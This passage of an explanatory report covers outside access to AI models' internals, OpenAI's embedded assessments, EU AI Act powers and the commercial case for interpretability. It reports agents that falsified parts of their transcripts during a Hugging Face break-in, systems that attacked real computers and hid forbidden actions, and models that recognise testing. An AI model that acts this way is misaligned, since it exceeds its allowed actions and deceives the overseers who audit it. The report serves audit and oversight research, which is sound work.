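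### Open-weight models

vLLM is one of the most widely used programs for serving language models, and it is open-source. IBM researchers have written a plugin for it called vLLM-Hook. A hook is code that the server runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point, such as the end of layer 40. The hook receives the activation at that point and can copy it for a probe to read, or steer the model by passing a changed version to the next layer.

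IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes a hypothetical bank that has adapted IBM's Granite 4.1 to recommend the bank's products. In 1% of cases, the model names a rival's similar product instead. The bank's staff would upload examples of the mistake, and the tool would find the connections that seem to cause it and apply a correction. IBM doesn't report how often such corrections work or what else they change. Anthropic found side effects when it steered Claude, which suggests that the bank should test both.

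Irene Ko, one of the plugin's developers, says it adds "almost no additional cost". IBM's article includes no measurement, but a rough calculation shows when her claim is plausible. Suppose a server runs the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for 100 users at 50 tokens a second each. Copying one layer's activations for those 5,000 tokens, at 16,384 bytes per token, moves about 82 MB a second. The link between a modern graphics processor and the rest of the server carries tens of gigabytes a second. Copying all 80 layers moves 6.6 GB a second, which would fill about 570 TB of storage a day. These figures leave out any slowdown from hooks, which can force the server to give up some speed optimisations.

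NNsight, a Python library for researchers, works in a similar way. Its users write ordinary code to read or replace values in any part of a model, or to compute gradients from them. They can run the code on their own machine or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service led from Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared processors, runs the user's code during the forward pass and returns only the values the user saves.

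The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at 2 bytes each and need at least eleven 80 GB processors. Through a service like NDIF, a researcher with a laptop could send such a model 1,000 prompts, save one layer's activation at the last token of each, and download only 33 MB. The main overhead is waiting, because each job shares the processors with other people's jobs and the results travel over the internet. This delay is acceptable for an experiment but not for a product that has to respond within a second.

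NDIF provides what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, and a closed lab could offer outsiders the same arrangement. This is easier for NDIF because its models' weights are already public, so it does no harm if a user's code sends a weight matrix back to the user. To prevent this, a closed lab would have to inspect the code or restrict what leaves its servers.

Researchers with access to a finished model still need to see how it was trained to find out where its behaviour came from. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' weights and training data, describes a Goodfire project on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire needed to see how the model was built to work out what those pairs had taught it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise needed Claude's training data to confirm why it had answered an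 English message in Russian.

### Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would begin what it calls embedded assessments. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

Goodfire's part concerns internals most directly. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside the company and analyse its models with Goodfire's own platform. The main purpose is to monitor and debug training runs. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises Goodfire's announcement, which adds that the researchers will have access to internal signals from training. Goodfire calls the work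 model forensics and hopes to find problems that conventional monitoring misses.

OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience for its work with Goodfire, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Customers may therefore get better models, but the agreement, as the companies describe it, doesn't give them readings of the models' internals. OpenAI decides who sees the results, whereas Goodfire's monitors on Baseten are for businesses that use open-weight models.

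thezvi writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That would have been over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire announced in February. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested $1 million in it in 2025. None of this makes the technical work worse, and a contractor with access to activations may well find more than an auditor without it. But a customer shouldn't count Goodfire's findings as an independent audit of OpenAI.

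### How deep evaluators' access goes

The other three organisations are closer to auditors. Apollo Research tests models for deception, METR measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Queries to selected models and checkpoints; reasoning traces, rewards, relevant code and data; monitoring systems |
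| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints; records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models; the tests and their results |
| Goodfire | Training runs, for monitoring and debugging | Model internals, including signals from training |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. Access to a checkpoint could mean being able to examine its weights or only to send it queries. Apollo's access means sending queries, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. By Charnock and colleagues' classification, Apollo could therefore query an unreleased model, read all its reasoning, and still have only black-box access.

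OpenAI calls the access "deep", and it includes source code, training data and discussions with staff, according to a quotation in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators can use this information to check things that activations can't show, such as whether training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Casper and colleagues have a separate term for access to such information, "outside-the-box" access. An evaluator can have a great deal of it without seeing any activations.

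The terms also limit what evaluators may see and publish. Apollo's six researchers have four months to test agreed claims, and a list of employees they may talk to. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how any redactions weaken them. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

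OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, so critics had expected more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

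Earlier evaluations had similar limits. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Anthropic later showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers for a report on the pace of development.

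Evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in had less to work with than one would expect in such a serious case. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages the agents had successfully falsified, and it couldn't rule out better forgeries. It also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

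Henry searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He reports the same result for OpenAI's 51 pages. This suggests that activations played little part in the published findings, though a word search can't prove that nobody at OpenAI examined them. Activations would have been useful because the agents couldn't edit a recording of them as easily as they could edit a transcript.

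The public record is clearer about government institutes' access to models than about their access to internals. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and given third-party assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final release candidates. It is unclear from that answer whether either institute could read activations.

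### What the European Commission can request

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask providers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 and Claude, for the technical documentation the Act requires them to keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can also request information for the independent scientific panel that advises it, if the panel shows that it needs the information. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline.

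Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

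The article doesn't mention activations or weights, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover a service like NDIF running on the provider's servers. A provider could still dispute whether a particular request was appropriate. If a provider refuses a request, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these fines to begin in August 2026. The Commission's powers don't entitle customers to any access, because the Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential.

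### The case for deeper audits

Casper and colleagues' case against black-box audits starts from how little an auditor can learn by trying prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible prompts of only 20 tokens. Random testing gives a limited guarantee even for ordinary traffic. If $n$ independent tests find no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

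$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail 0.1% of the time, which is 1,000 failures a day if it answers a million calls a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

White-box access helps with each of these problems. Gradients show which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to a chosen failure, so the auditor doesn't have to search at random. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse. Activations may reveal that the model recognised it was being tested, as Anthropic's probes and NLAs have suggested for Claude.

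Other researchers have tried to specify how much access is enough. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed structured access, in which outside researchers use a special interface that gives them more access than customers have, but not the weights themselves. Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine black-box, grey-box or white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This scale is harder to apply but more useful for deciding whether to trust a result, since an auditor with white-box access for two days can still find very little.

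Interpretability tools may also be too immature to justify the trouble of exposing internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the same Google DeepMind team as Smith, said in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. Henry quotes this as a point against his own argument because the description fits the Hugging Face incident rather well. OpenAI has since added probes to its monitoring, so the objection is now weaker for simple detectors than for tools meant to explain a whole episode.

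### Security and secrecy

Labs' main worry about white-box access is that someone will steal the weights. A limit on outgoing data can reduce that risk. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If an auditor's code runs on the lab's servers and can send out at most 100 MB a day, copying the weights would take nearly four years. Each day, the auditor could still export thousands of probe scores, or one layer's activations for about 6,000 tokens.

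Such a limit doesn't protect secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as an unusual architecture or a training method. Anthropic took secrets like these seriously enough to redact METR's report on the company's pace of development. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish writes that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Commercial and safety reasons both favor redaction here, so outsiders can't tell which was behind a particular one.

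Labs also have to secure every new interface. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in the same plan that the law require independent testing and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. He evidently thinks a lab can tighten security and admit auditors at the same time, which is reasonable for a few vetted people on its premises. OpenAI's protocols likewise provide for a secure on-site environment.

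None of this transfers easily to customers. An auditor needs deep access for a few weeks, and the lab can check who the auditor is. A customer needs a few narrow readings on every call for years, and a large provider has too many customers to vet each one as it would an embedded researcher. So even the strongest arguments for white-box audits don't show that customers should receive activations. The strongest security objections also don't apply to giving customers a single score for invented names.

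### Commercial incentives

A provider that wants to sell to banks or hospitals has a good reason to offer some evidence of how its model works. Amodei writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the lack of such evidence keeps models out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses. He calls it a legal barrier in mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He says Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations, and invites competitors who dislike this to invest in the field themselves.

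He may overestimate the demand for internal evidence in particular. A lender can often explain a decision by changing the application and sending it to the model again, which needs only ordinary API access. Internal readings have a clearer advantage for continuous monitoring because they can reveal a problem while the model is still working.

Competition from open-weight models adds some pressure to expose internals. Baseten's models are now in public preview on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI, and general availability is due in early 2027. According to Baseten, businesses can run models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 there and pay through their existing Microsoft contracts. The announcement doesn't mention Goodfire's monitors, but this arrangement removes much of the administrative work that keeps companies with closed providers. A company that wants readings of a model's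 internals for a routine task, such as sorting emails, can increasingly get a suitable model without running its own servers.

Closed providers still have an advantage on the hardest tasks. IBM cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which 84 of the 150 highest-performing models are open-weight, but only one of those is in the top ten. Providers know that a customer who needs the best available model will probably accept it without readings.

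The computation needed to serve a signal varies widely. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a dictionary of 131,000 features on one layer requires about 131,000 × 8,192 = 1.07 billion multiplications per token. The model itself needs about 70 billion, so the dictionary adds 1.5%. A dictionary of 34 million features, the size of Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, would need about 279 billion on the same layer, four times as many as the model. A provider could reduce this by computing only the features a customer selected.

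Customer support could cost the provider more than computation. The monitor in the earlier example raised 5,588 alerts in 100,000 sessions, nearly all of them false. If one alert in 100 led to a support request that cost €20 to answer, the total would be about €1,100, or just over a cent per session. Compatibility is probably the larger burden, because every model update can break the rules customers have built on a feature. The provider then has to delay the update, maintain the old model or deal with the complaints.

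Warnings can also change who is legally responsible for a mistake. In the US case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm and $L$ the size of the loss. In the earlier example of a €2 check and a €50 mistake, with 2% of answers wrong, the expected loss is €1, so the company can reasonably skip the check. If a probe then raises the probability to 28% for one answer, the expected loss becomes €14, and skipping the check looks careless. A customer who receives warnings therefore needs the staff to act on them.

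A provider that shows customers the warning score can argue that they had a chance to prevent the harm. If it computes the score but keeps it private, its logs may later show that it had evidence of the problem. The EU's new product liability directive makes this a practical concern because it covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence to injured people. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The directive covers harm to individuals rather than a business's lost profits, so it would matter more for a medical chatbot than for a tool that sorts invoices. These rules could lead a cautious legal department to recommend either showing a score or never computing it.

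### What the labs say interpretability is for

Labs' stated priorities mostly concern their own safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now focuses on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

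One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes monitors that read activations more valuable. It also makes reasoning summaries less useful to customers, because a summary can't include steps the model never wrote down.

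The other pressure comes from incidents in which Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted. Goodfire is doing the same kind of forensic work at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025, when it described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure.

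Amodei set a goal for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. At the time, he also opposed legally requiring companies to run such checks, because the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to say what a law should require. Their immaturity is also a reason not to sell a signal as a guarantee, but a provider could still offer the signal with published error rates.

Anthropic has tested customer access at least once, with the 2024 Beta Steering API, which excluded production use. Google has ruled out logprobs for Gemini 3.X, if its forum reply reflects company policy. OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning. Amodei's commercial plan is closer to a promise than any of these, but it doesn't specify what customers would receive. For example, a bank might get a written explanation that Anthropic's staff had prepared with internal tools, while the API reply stayed the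 same.
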